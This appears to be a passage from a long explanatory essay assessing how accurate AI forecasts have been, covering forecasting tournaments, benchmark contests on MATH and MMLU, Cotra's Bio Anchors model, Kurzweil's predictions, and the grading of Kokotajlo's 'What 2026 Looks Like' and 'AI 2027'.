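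Individual talent doesn't explain all of this. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* describes the winning strategy as picking the top performers and grouping them together, so superforecasters had better teammates in their second year than in their first. Mellers and her colleagues also found that more than half of the improvement from training, teams and elite grouping came from reducing noise, the random scatter in people's probabilities. Reducing noise does little when forecasters all share a wrong assumption, such as one about how fast a technology will improve.

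The questions also had short horizons, from a few weeks to several months according to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021). In Tetlock's earlier research, experts' accuracy had fallen towards chance for forecasts five years ahead. AI Impacts warns that the project's findings may not apply to technology or to distant events, although people who did well on one kind of geopolitical question tended to do well on others. It lists past performance in the same broad domain first among the factors correlated with accurate forecasting.

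A reliable ranking needs many questions. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) recommend starting with thousands of forecasters and at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months. Suppose, for example, that some independent events each have an 80 per cent chance of happening, and that one forecaster always says 80 per cent while another always says 70. The first forecaster's Brier score (lower is better) is 0.05 lower than the second's when an event happens and 0.15 higher when it doesn't, so the first forecaster wins only if more than three quarters of the events happen. The chance of this is about 87 per cent over 100 questions but only 41 per cent over four, because all four events have to happen.

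### The contest on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned a contest about AI on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate predictions. They forecast the best score any AI system would achieve on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. One, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams. Another, MATH, contains problems from contests for strong high-school students, on which a small group of computer science undergraduates had scored between 40 and 90 per cent. The other two tested video recognition and the ability to classify images altered to fool the system.

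| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters were close on video, slightly too optimistic about altered images, and far too low on MATH. The best MATH score at the time of the forecast was about 7 per cent, and according to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, they thought it extremely unlikely that any model would pass 20 per cent within the year. Steinhardt had expected even less progress, and their forecast of about 52 per cent by June 2025 had surprised him because it seemed so high. The Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), which covered results up to January 2025, resolved at 94.8 per cent.

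The researchers who built MATH had a technical reason for caution. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) reports that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew, unlike on most other text benchmarks. If that trend continued, the researchers wrote, substantial progress would require better algorithms "rather than just scale". The record in June 2022 did not refute this claim about what progress would require. It was set by Minerva, a language model that Google had trained further on 26 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of mathematical text, so size was not its only advantage.

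The MATH paper even contained a sign that progress might come quickly. After training on an extra collection of mathematics problems, a model with 0.1 billion parameters did about as well as one with 13 billion. But the researchers found that models did worse when they wrote out their own solutions step by step before answering, a technique that later helped raise scores on MATH. The researchers understood the models of early 2021 well and were right that scale alone looked insufficient, but they couldn't tell from their analysis that someone would find the missing improvements in less than a year and a half.

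Some of the Hypermind forecasters' error may have come from the contest itself. The average payout was only about $80 per person for each benchmark, and the website limited how widely forecasters could spread their probabilities. Steinhardt could partly check these explanations because he had paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record and an interest in AI, for a MATH forecast without those limits. Minerva's 2022 score was around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026, so better pay and a better interface hadn't been enough to prevent the surprise.

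### Expert forecasts after the first surprise

Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting*, compared several groups' forecasts for the same two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, a year later. He had registered his own forecasts in July 2022, after Minerva's release. The 2023 MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, both well within the range he expected. Metaculus did about as well. The Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH but were again far too low on MMLU.

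Technical knowledge made it possible to spot the MMLU error in advance. The Hypermind median for June 2023 was 72.5 per cent, but Steinhardt pointed out in 2022 that combining two existing models, Minerva and DeepMind's Chinchilla, would already give about 74.2. He could tell from this that the forecast was low for a year ahead, without considering the forecasters' past scores. GPT-4 then scored 86.4 per cent.

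Steinhardt also checked whether his reasons had been right, which a score can't show. MATH accuracy had risen by 18 points to 69.6 per cent after OpenAI trained GPT-4 further on mathematics. He had identified most of the sources of improvement and roughly how much each would add. But he had forgotten that larger models usually get more training data as well, and had not considered that the next record-holder might use fewer tokens of specialised mathematical text than Minerva (1.5 billion against 26 billion). These omissions partly cancelled out, so his forecast was somewhat better than his reasoning.

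Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself first, followed by the AI experts and then the superforecasters from another tournament, with Hypermind last. This ranking is weak evidence for choosing between them, partly because it relied on two benchmarks. The other tournament had also asked for forecasts for 2024 rather than 2023, and the 2024 results weren't in yet, so he judged those forecasts against Metaculus' newer estimates.

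### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

That other tournament was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and biological risks answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about the rest of the century. They could earn money for accuracy and for persuading each other. FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

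By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. According to FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best group was 0.18 standard deviations ahead of the worst, which was not statistically significant. Both did much better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

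Two very simple algorithms did at least as well as the individual forecasters. One predicted that nothing would change, and the other extended the current trend. FRI explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly. "No change" would have been a terrible forecast for the AI benchmarks, so its good average must have come from other questions. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, much more than the gap between superforecasters and experts. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change forecast, but none that they beat trend extrapolation.

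An observer who looked only at overall accuracy would have no reason to prefer either group. On AI alone, the experts did better:

| Outcome | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Ratio | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 | 1.9 |

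QuALITY tests understanding of long passages of text. On the Olympiad, the experts' forecast of 8.6 per cent was close to the 8 per cent Christiano gave in the bet he lost to Yudkowsky, while the superforecasters were much more doubtful. Neither group did well. Across the four outcomes, the experts gave what happened an average probability of 24.6 per cent and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent, so someone who said 50 per cent each time would have beaten both.

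### How strongly do the four outcomes favour the experts?

If the outcomes were independent, an observer could multiply the four ratios and get about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, or six bits of evidence. If she started from even odds, she would then be more than 98 per cent confident that the experts were the better judges of near-term AI progress.

The four outcomes were probably not independent, because they all depended on language models improving faster than most people expected. If they had been independent, the experts' forecasts would have implied a chance of about 1 in 500 that all four would occur, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000. But if one cause drove them all so completely that any world in which an AI won Olympiad gold would also have had the three high benchmark scores, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the gold, the least likely of them. The experts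 put that chance at 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters at 2.3 per cent. The ratio then falls to 3.7 to 1, and the observer should be only about 79 per cent confident in the experts.

The true ratio is probably somewhere in between. For example, if one cause had driven the two mathematics results and another had driven the results on the two tests of reading and knowledge, the ratio would be about 13 to 1 (3.7 × 3.5). A better estimate would require each group's probability for the whole combination of results. The ratios for the three benchmarks also depend on how one divides the range of possible scores, since a benchmark doesn't have a yes-or-no outcome.

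Even 13 to 1 may overstate how much the experts knew about AI, because climate experts were also more optimistic than superforecasters about their own field's technology, and they were wrong. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the experts predicted 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters 0.32, but the result was 0.01. If specialists generally expect too much of their own field, AI experts would appear to have good foresight whenever AI moved unusually fast, like the forecasters in Denrell and Fang's model whose successes came from predicting extreme outcomes too often.

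The AI experts may also have been better informed about recent news. Minerva's result came out close to the deadline for the first round of forecasts. Steinhardt reports that the superforecasters missed it, and in that round the 95th percentile of their forecast for MATH in 2024 was only 55 per cent, barely above a score that a model had already achieved. He thinks some experts may have done better just because they had heard of the result. One participant in both the XPT and Hypermind said in a comment on Steinhardt's review that they had stayed out of the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's score months before the public. A forecaster whose good AI record comes from such access may lose the advantage when they change jobs.

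The experts' lead still has some value. If AI Impacts is right that past performance in the same domain is the best guide, someone interested in AI should give these four outcomes more weight than the questions about hydrogen. But she should decide this before looking at the scores. Otherwise it is tempting to count all 38 questions to defend the superforecasters, or only these four to defend the experts.

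One forecast also shows how discussion can make experts less accurate. Experts and superforecasters both ended with medians of roughly $100 million to $180 million for the cost of the most expensive training run in 2030. A commenter on the Planned Obsolescence post who had read the full report said that the experts started much higher and lowered their estimates after talking with the superforecasters, who raised theirs only a little. The post predicted that the largest run would cost more than $1 billion by 2025. If the true figure for 2030 is anywhere near that, the experts will have become less accurate by moving towards people with better general records.

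### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

FRI had hoped that near-term accuracy would show whose views on distant risks deserved more trust. The median expert gave a 6 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100, from all causes, and the median superforecaster gave 1 per cent, with the widest gap on AI. But the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero, and the most and least accurate forecasters held similar ranges of views.

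This is a good reason not to cite the 38 questions as evidence for either side. It doesn't show that the 6 per cent and 1 per cent forecasts are equally reasonable, because no outcome has tested either yet. It also doesn't show that forecasting skill is useless for long-run questions. Showing that would require comparing short-run accuracy with long-run accuracy, and the XPT's long-run forecasts can't be scored yet.

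A real relationship could also have gone undetected. Random error in two measurements pulls the correlation between them towards zero:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

A reliability of 1 means a measure contains no random error. As an invented example, suppose the true correlation is 0.4, and the reliability is 0.2 for a score based on 38 questions and 0.5 for a single extinction estimate. The expected measured correlation would then be about 0.13, and a sample of 169 people is too small to distinguish that reliably from zero.

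Extinction estimates seem to be noisy, at least among the public. A commenter on FRI's announcement noted that members of the public gave risks about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as 1 in 10 million, than in percentages. An FRI employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that experts and superforecasters were probably less susceptible to it.

A more basic reason for the missing correlation may be that people with opposite views on risk made similar near-term forecasts. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports significantly more agreement about near-term AI outcomes than about AI risks. When a worried and an unworried forecaster give a benchmark score the same probability, no result can favour either. They disagree about what happens after AI becomes very capable, and a mathematics benchmark provides little evidence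 about that. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that slow feedback and "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes" made the standard format a poor fit for such questions.

The makeup of the groups also complicates the comparison. Readers of the announcement pointed out that about 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks unusually seriously, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Among the experts, 51 per cent dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. One commenter suspected that experts willing to spend months on a seemingly unpaid side project about extinction were more open to unusual ideas than their colleagues. The experts' 6 per cent estimate may therefore differ from what a random sample of specialists would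 have given.

Because forecasts for 2100 can't yet be checked, FRI also scored participants on how well they predicted each other's forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. Research cited by Mellers and colleagues gives such measures some support, since it found that people whose judgements were closest to the group average were among the most accurate. But the method rewards forecasters for knowing the consensus, and the XPT consensus on AI benchmarks was far too low. If participants shared a similar blind spot about AI risk, predicting each other's forecasts well would not necessarily mean understanding the risk better.

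The next group of questions resolves in 2030 and includes whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9 per cent chance and the superforecasters 1 per cent. As with the Olympiad bet, only the less likely outcome would provide much evidence about the forecasters. A "yes" would favour the experts by a factor of 9, but a "no" would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09.

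### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus that found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters tended to expect faster progress than occurred. A later analysis found that Metaculus had a worse Brier score on some AI questions than across all its questions, so even a good forecasting site's overall record may overstate its accuracy on AI.

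A survey by the AI Digest tested a more optimistic group. Its 421 forecasters, most of whom it recruited through social media and a newsletter, predicted several measures of AI progress for the end of 2025. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10 per cent chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Epoch AI reviewed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Some participants had also given ranges that they thought were 80 per cent likely to contain the true value:

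| Measure | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
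| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

These forecasters overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores and public concern, and underestimated Cybench scores, OSWorld scores and revenue. On the five benchmarks, an average of 81 per cent of their ranges contained the result, close to the intended 80. (Epoch raised the OSWorld result from 66.3 per cent after publication, so the OSWorld share may be based on the lower figure.) They look much better calibrated than the Hypermind forecasters, but all the ranges for a benchmark were checked against the same outcome, so the table contains five tests of calibration rather than several hundred.

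The comparison with the XPT also doesn't show that people who expect rapid progress are better forecasters. The AI Digest's participants forecast one year ahead rather than two or three, and they already knew about the surprises of 2022 and 2023.

Technical details help to explain two of the errors. Some forecasters expected SWE-bench Verified scores near 90 per cent because companies tune their models for it and scores tend to climb quickly once they reach the middle of the scale. Epoch's reviewer thought these arguments were sound and did not think forecasters in general should update much because of the overshoot. On Cybench, some forecasters wrongly assumed that companies would avoid reporting high scores that might bring more scrutiny, which was a forecast about corporate incentives as much as about AI.

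The nearly perfect median forecast for FrontierMath combined two errors in opposite directions. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25 per cent, up from a previous best of 2 per cent. The median forecast was about 30 per cent below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10 per cent above it afterwards. The later forecasters were relying on OpenAI's own test. Epoch's tests decided the final result, and they gave o3 at most 18.7 per cent. Someone who had checked who ran the test would have had a reason to expect a somewhat lower score.

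Revenue was the largest miss, even though these forecasters were probably more confident of rapid AI progress than almost anyone else. They guessed too low partly because the AI Digest had given them an old starting figure. It put combined annualised revenue at $4.7 billion, using OpenAI's figure from August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling from the correct base would have given $19.2 billion, still far below the actual $30.4 billion, so they also underestimated the growth rate.

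They also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of dangerous capabilities. The medians were 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 65 for model autonomy, and 30 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose. Many had doubted that models could give much help to people with only basic training. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no result because OpenAI dropped the category.

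Epoch also compared participants by when they expected human-level machines. Those who expected them by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later. The later group's average accuracy score was slightly higher (0.059 against −0.014, with individual scores running from about −6 to 2), but chance could easily produce a difference that small (p = 0.39). The year's results therefore gave almost no reason to trust either group's timelines over the other's.

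A larger survey might have found a difference in accuracy without settling the dispute about when AGI will arrive. Epoch contrasts Eli Lifland, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, whose median date for AGI was around 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that it will take several more decades. A person can expect AGI late because she thinks benchmarks will improve slowly or that high scores mean little for real work. Someone with the second view could predict every benchmark in the survey correctly and still disagree with Lifland by decades.

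## How have individual forecasters and their methods fared?

Outside tournaments, forecasters choose their own questions and wording, and many grade their own answers. A good record can then come from sound judgement, a sound method or one lucky assumption, while a single wrong number can produce a bad record from a method that would otherwise have worked.

### Dates that stay the same distance away

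Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, the earliest from the 1950s. Of the 62 they classed as expert, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than non-experts. They had expected this because experts need feedback to improve, and nobody gets feedback on when human-level AI will arrive while it doesn't yet exist.

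Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that Armstrong and Sotala's data could not support their comparison of experts with non-experts, and both of them accepted this. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the dataset never recorded who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column showing how each person reached a prediction, in which "expert authority" was one possible entry. Five people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecasters' background. Among researchers working on general AI, 54 per cent of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 per cent for other AI researchers and 13 per cent for people who were neither researchers nor futurists.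 These differences don't show which group was more accurate.

Forecasters who habitually predict that AI is the same number of years away can even end up with a good record. In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, and in 2022 she put the same questions to a mostly new panel. The blogger Scott Alexander graded both surveys in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The 2016 panel was too early on six milestones and too late on six, and by his judgment it was exactly right that AI would be able to write a high-school history essay in 2023. The 2022 panel was too late on all nine milestones he could score. ChatGPT met five of them three months after the survey, though the panel had expected them to take four to ten years. The panel also gave 2027 as the date for a poker milestone that a program had passed in 2019.

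In the six years between the surveys, the typical predicted date moved back by three years. Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a delay that sounded reasonable, such as a few years for an easy task and fifty for a hard one. In 2016 those delays happened to be about right, so the first survey's accuracy was not a good reason to trust the second.

### How accurate was Kurzweil?

Kurzweil expects technology to improve exponentially, and in 1999 he published long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019. By his own count, 127 of 147 predictions (86 per cent) were right or nearly right. Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to grade them. One group judged 42 per cent true or weakly true, and a second group 30 per cent. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that assessors found 24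 per cent of the predictions for 2019 true or weakly true and 67 per cent false or weakly false. Dan Luu, a software engineer, compared futurists' methods in 2022. He checked a Wikipedia list that one of Kurzweil's admirers had cited for the 86 per cent figure and found that 7 per cent of it was accurate.

These graders did not all mark the same list, and they also differed in how generously they read vague claims. *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions*, a reply on the LessWrong forum, defends the volunteers' judgement against Luu's doubts and counts several of the disputed predictions as true.

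The grader also partly decides how many predictions to count. Kurzweil wrote that "intelligent roads" would be in use for long-distance travel by 2009, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true. The sentence scores 50 per cent if counted as two predictions, but is wrong if counted as one. The choice matters even more when several claims depend on the same assumption. Suppose a futurist makes nine correct predictions and a tenth that fails, along with three further claims that depend on it. The score is 90 per cent if the grader counts the four failed claims as one prediction and 69 per cent if the grader counts them separately.

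Luu traces many of Kurzweil's errors to his method of extending a curve without asking what produced it. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year and would gain more than a year every year within a decade. The actual gain was then about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and it was not accelerating. Kurzweil also expected computers to improve at an accelerating rate, although chip engineers already expected smaller transistors to stop bringing the usual gains in speed, which Luu recalls being taught as standard material in undergraduate classes. In both cases, someone who knew the subject could have seen the problem before any forecast came due.

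### Does knowing the subject improve accuracy?

Luu thinks forecasters do better when they know their subject in detail. None of the well-known futurists he took from a Wikipedia list scored above 10 per cent for accuracy, and he attributes their poor results to applying a few big ideas to subjects they knew only superficially. He contrasts them with Steve Yegge, a programmer at Amazon and later Google, who made nine predictions about software in 2004 and got about half of them right. Luu also praises internal Microsoft memos from the 1990s, whose writers understood the internet in enough detail to foresee that the browser would become more important than any operating system.

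Luu admits that the comparison is weakened by his having chosen the accurate forecasters from memory, after the Wikipedia list had produced none, when he already knew they had done well. Yegge also looked only five to ten years ahead and predicted mostly moderate changes. Luu answers that the futurists did badly on short-range predictions too, and that Yegge stayed accurate after Luu first noticed him. The second point is stronger, because Luu couldn't have selected Yegge for successes that hadn't happened yet, but he checked the later predictions only informally.

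The economist Bryan Caplan had the best score in the comparison, winning all 23 of his settled public bets, but this had little to do with expertise. He mostly waited for someone to make an extravagant claim and bet against it, once offering odds of 1 to 100. His record shows good judgement about which bets to accept, but someone using this method can never predict a large change until it is nearly certain. Luu's examples are therefore good evidence that ignorance of a subject ruins forecasts, but much weaker evidence of how much knowledge improves them. Linch (2022), in *[Linkpost] Dan Luu*, notes that other reviewers, including the research group Arb, had judged futurists less harshly.

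### Bio Anchors and one wrong number

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published Bio Anchors, a model of when AI would match human abilities. She set out each step, so readers can see which one failed.

She began with the compute needed to train such an AI. Nobody knew the amount, so she averaged several guesses based on biology, giving more weight to the more plausible ones. Some started from the computing power of the human brain and assumed the AI had to learn tasks of different lengths, from seconds to years. The highest guess was about 10⁴⁵ operations, an estimate of all the calculations animal brains performed over the course of evolution. GPT-3, the most advanced model at the time, had taken about 10²³ operations to train.

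Next she estimated how fast developers would close the gap. Effective compute, which counts both the amount of calculation and how well developers use it, grows each year by

yearly growth = spending × compute per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

where each term is a yearly multiple, so that 1.3 means an increase of 30 per cent. If growth is constant, the wait is

years = log(compute needed ÷ compute available) ÷ log(yearly growth)

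Cotra's full calculation gave a median date in the early 2050s. By 2026, few people who expected current methods to succeed still thought it would take that long.

Alexander reviewed the model that year in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using a report card that John Crox had compiled from Epoch AI's data. Cotra had been close on spending and on the price of compute, so she had more or less foreseen the boom in data centres. Her larger error was to assume that algorithms would improve by 30 per cent a year, when the figure in the report card was 200 per cent. She had also ignored the trend towards longer training runs, which mattered less. Overall, she expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. When Crox put the measured rates into a later version of the model by Tom Davidson, which also allows for AI speeding up AI research, its estimate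 moved from 2043 to 2030.

A simplified version shows how much depended on the algorithms. Suppose that developers had to close a gap of 10¹², roughly the size Alexander mentions, at a constant rate:

| Assumptions | Yearly growth | Wait from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's figures | 3.6 | 21.6 years |
| Only algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3 | 13.1 years |
| All rates corrected | 10.7 | 11.7 years |

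Cotra's growth rate accounts for more than eight of the ten years of error. A tenfold mistake about the compute needed would have moved the date by less than two years at that rate. Critics had focused on the strange biological guesses, which turned out to matter much less.

Cotra based her rate of algorithmic progress mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet halved about every 16 months, an improvement of about 68 per cent a year. She then lowered the rate, partly because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at a kind of AI that nobody has built. With the unadjusted 68 per cent, the simplified model gives a wait of about 18 years. So her adjustment caused three or four years of the error, and relying on image recognition caused about five. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ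 tenfold between tasks. It is slow on an easy task like matching AlexNet, where researchers have already found the simple efficiency gains, and much faster at the frontier.

Cotra had said openly that she had done very little research on algorithmic trends and had spent less time on them than on any other part of the model. nostalgebraist quoted this in a critique. His main criticism, which Alexander thinks was mistaken, was that the model merely restated the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. But nostalgebraist added, almost in passing, that the forecast for algorithms rested on one paper about image classifiers. A reader who followed up that remark could have found the model's worst flaw without waiting to see how Cotra's forecast turned out.

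The model was also too confident. It gave less than a 10 per cent chance to a date as early as the median that Alexander now considers current. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had objected that the model treated uncertain quantities, such as algorithmic progress, as fixed numbers. If Cotra had given equal chances to algorithmic progress of 30, 68 and 200 per cent, the simplified model would have put a third of its probability on a wait of only 13 years, and she would have had far less reason to be surprised.

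The structure of Bio Anchors mostly held up, so it would have been a mistake to reject the model because of its headline date. But AGI has not arrived, so Alexander's favourable verdict relies on comparing the corrected date of 2030 with what informed people now expect. If they are wrong too, the corrected model may be no better than the original. Alexander also can't tell whether averaging the biological guesses worked by design or by luck. Yudkowsky had expected an earlier date for a different reason. He thought a new approach to AI would make the calculation irrelevant, but by Alexander's account no such approach has appeared.

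### Kokotajlo's story of 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo was looking at Cotra's work on compute trends when he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. The essay tells a year-by-year story about AI, with each year building on the last. It gives few probabilities, so a grader can't compute a Brier score and has to decide what counts as a prediction and whether it came true.

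*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 of Kokotajlo's claims about 2022 to 2024 and judges 19 right, 9 ambiguous and 7 wrong. (The post gives totals of 8 ambiguous and 6 wrong, but its yearly figures add up to 9 and 7.) Kokotajlo got 7 of 9 claims right for 2022 and 7 of 16 for 2024. These scores are rough and not fully independent, because the grader spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition and changed several after showing them to Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's co-author on *AI 2027*.

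Kokotajlo reviewed the essay himself in an interview for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). He had expected language models to write "notes to self" before answering, which resembles what researchers now call chain of thought. He had also expected them to work in groups of agents that call on and check each other, and chatbot revenue to cover training costs by 2023. He says he made these predictions by asking what the obvious next step would be with the technology of 2021, and that he was somewhat lucky with the exact years.

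Kokotajlo was wrong about how AI agents would learn. He expected companies to train language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, coding and web research. He had not worked out that processing video games would be expensive and bring in little money. He also predicted far more AI propaganda than anyone has observed, with political groups splitting off into separate versions of the internet. He expected new factories to end the chip shortage in 2024. The outside grader also found his technical claims more accurate than his social ones. This suggests that his success came from knowing the technology, since the same storytelling method did worse when he applied it to politics and factories.

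Kokotajlo predicted that nobody would train a substantially bigger model in 2024 than the year before. The outside grader listed this among his most impressive predictions, while Collier cited it as a miss because companies did train some bigger models. Both views are defensible because "substantially" is vague.

Collier asked Kokotajlo how much this record should make her believe *AI 2027*, the scenario he and his colleagues published in 2025. In it, AI takes over coding and then AI research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either," he said. He pointed out that *AI 2027* covers fewer years than the first forecast but more technological change. The first essay followed AI from text prediction to agents, and *AI 2027* adds new architectures, AI that keeps learning after its release and an intelligence explosion. His record is therefore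 a reason to take his account of the next products seriously, but it can't show that he is right about an intelligence explosion, because none of the claims graded so far involved one.

### The authors grade *AI 2027*

The predictions for 2025 provided a first test of that extra trust. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario by comparing how fast each measure had moved with how fast the scenario said it would. Overall, progress ran at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace.

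AI progress was slower than the scenario predicted, but a reader who dismissed it as science fiction would have missed that OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The outside grader thought Kokotajlo's first essay, *What 2026 Looks Like*, had underestimated AI's abilities, so a reader who adjusted his next forecast upwards to compensate would have made it less accurate.

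The team's largest benchmark miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. They predicted that the top score would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5. They expected OpenAI's valuation to reach $500 billion in June, but it did so in October. They also predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and now estimate the lead at two months at most.

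Several of the results depend on how the team scored the predictions. They averaged by category because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned compute, which they thought deserved less weight. If each prediction counts equally, the mean pace is 75 per cent and the median 84. Their method gave the less flattering figure, which is some evidence against biased self-grading. Progress on METR's time horizons, measured at 80 per cent reliability, was 1.04 times as fast as their model's central path but only 0.66 times as fast as the line they had published, which contained an error. Readers who relied on the original graph can reasonably use the lower figure. AI's contribution to software research also fell behind the scenario, mainly because the team had since lowered its estimate of that contribution in early 2025.

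The team's verdict that most of the descriptive predictions were on pace is harder to check. They had written that developers would update models "frequently", and one reader complained that this could mean monthly or daily. They also admit that their account of how companies train AI to follow written rules was already true when they published it. *Situational Awareness*, a scorecard for Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay of the same name, notes that scorecards give the most weight to the most concrete predictions because those are the easiest to grade, even when vaguer claims about strategy matter more. *AI 2027*'s figures for 2025, for example, do not test its forecast of an intelligence explosion.

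### The sceptics' records

Both enthusiasts and sceptics have made bad predictions about AI since the field's early years. In a talk about AI forecasts, Armstrong said that researchers at the 1956 Dartmouth conference expected to get close to general AI in a few months of work. Nine years later, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus claimed that AI had nearly reached its limit. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines Dreyfus's critique, Kurzweil's predictions and John Searle's Chinese Room argument. Searle argued that a program could behave exactly like someone who understands Chinese without understanding anything. Armstrong and Sotala had noted in 2012 that, on some readings, even an AI that behaved perfectly like a human would not count against this argument. The argument may be sound, but it can't be used to judge how accurate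 Searle is as a forecaster.

Brooks has made his predictions easier to check than most sceptics have. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel that run to 2050, and a year later he began grading them annually in *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01*. He predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. In January 2024 he marked this prediction correct, counting large language models as the next big thing. The timing was good, but language models are a form of deep learning, so a stricter grader could have left the question open.

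Gary Marcus's best-known forecast is the title of his March 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. The essay set no date or score for testing that claim. GPT-4 came out a year later and was much better than GPT-3, so the forecast looks wrong, but Marcus could answer that he had meant reliability and that GPT-4 still made things up. He published clearer predictions before GPT-4's release, saying that it would still invent facts and reason unreliably, and that it would not be AGI. He was right, but many people who expected much faster progress also predicted these failures, so they don't favour either side. Kokotajlo's 2021 story, for example, had AI agents that were still unreliable at most tasks in 2024.

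Marcus also offered Elon Musk a bet that will be more informative. He named five tasks, including working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description, and said AI would be able to do no more than two of them in 2029.

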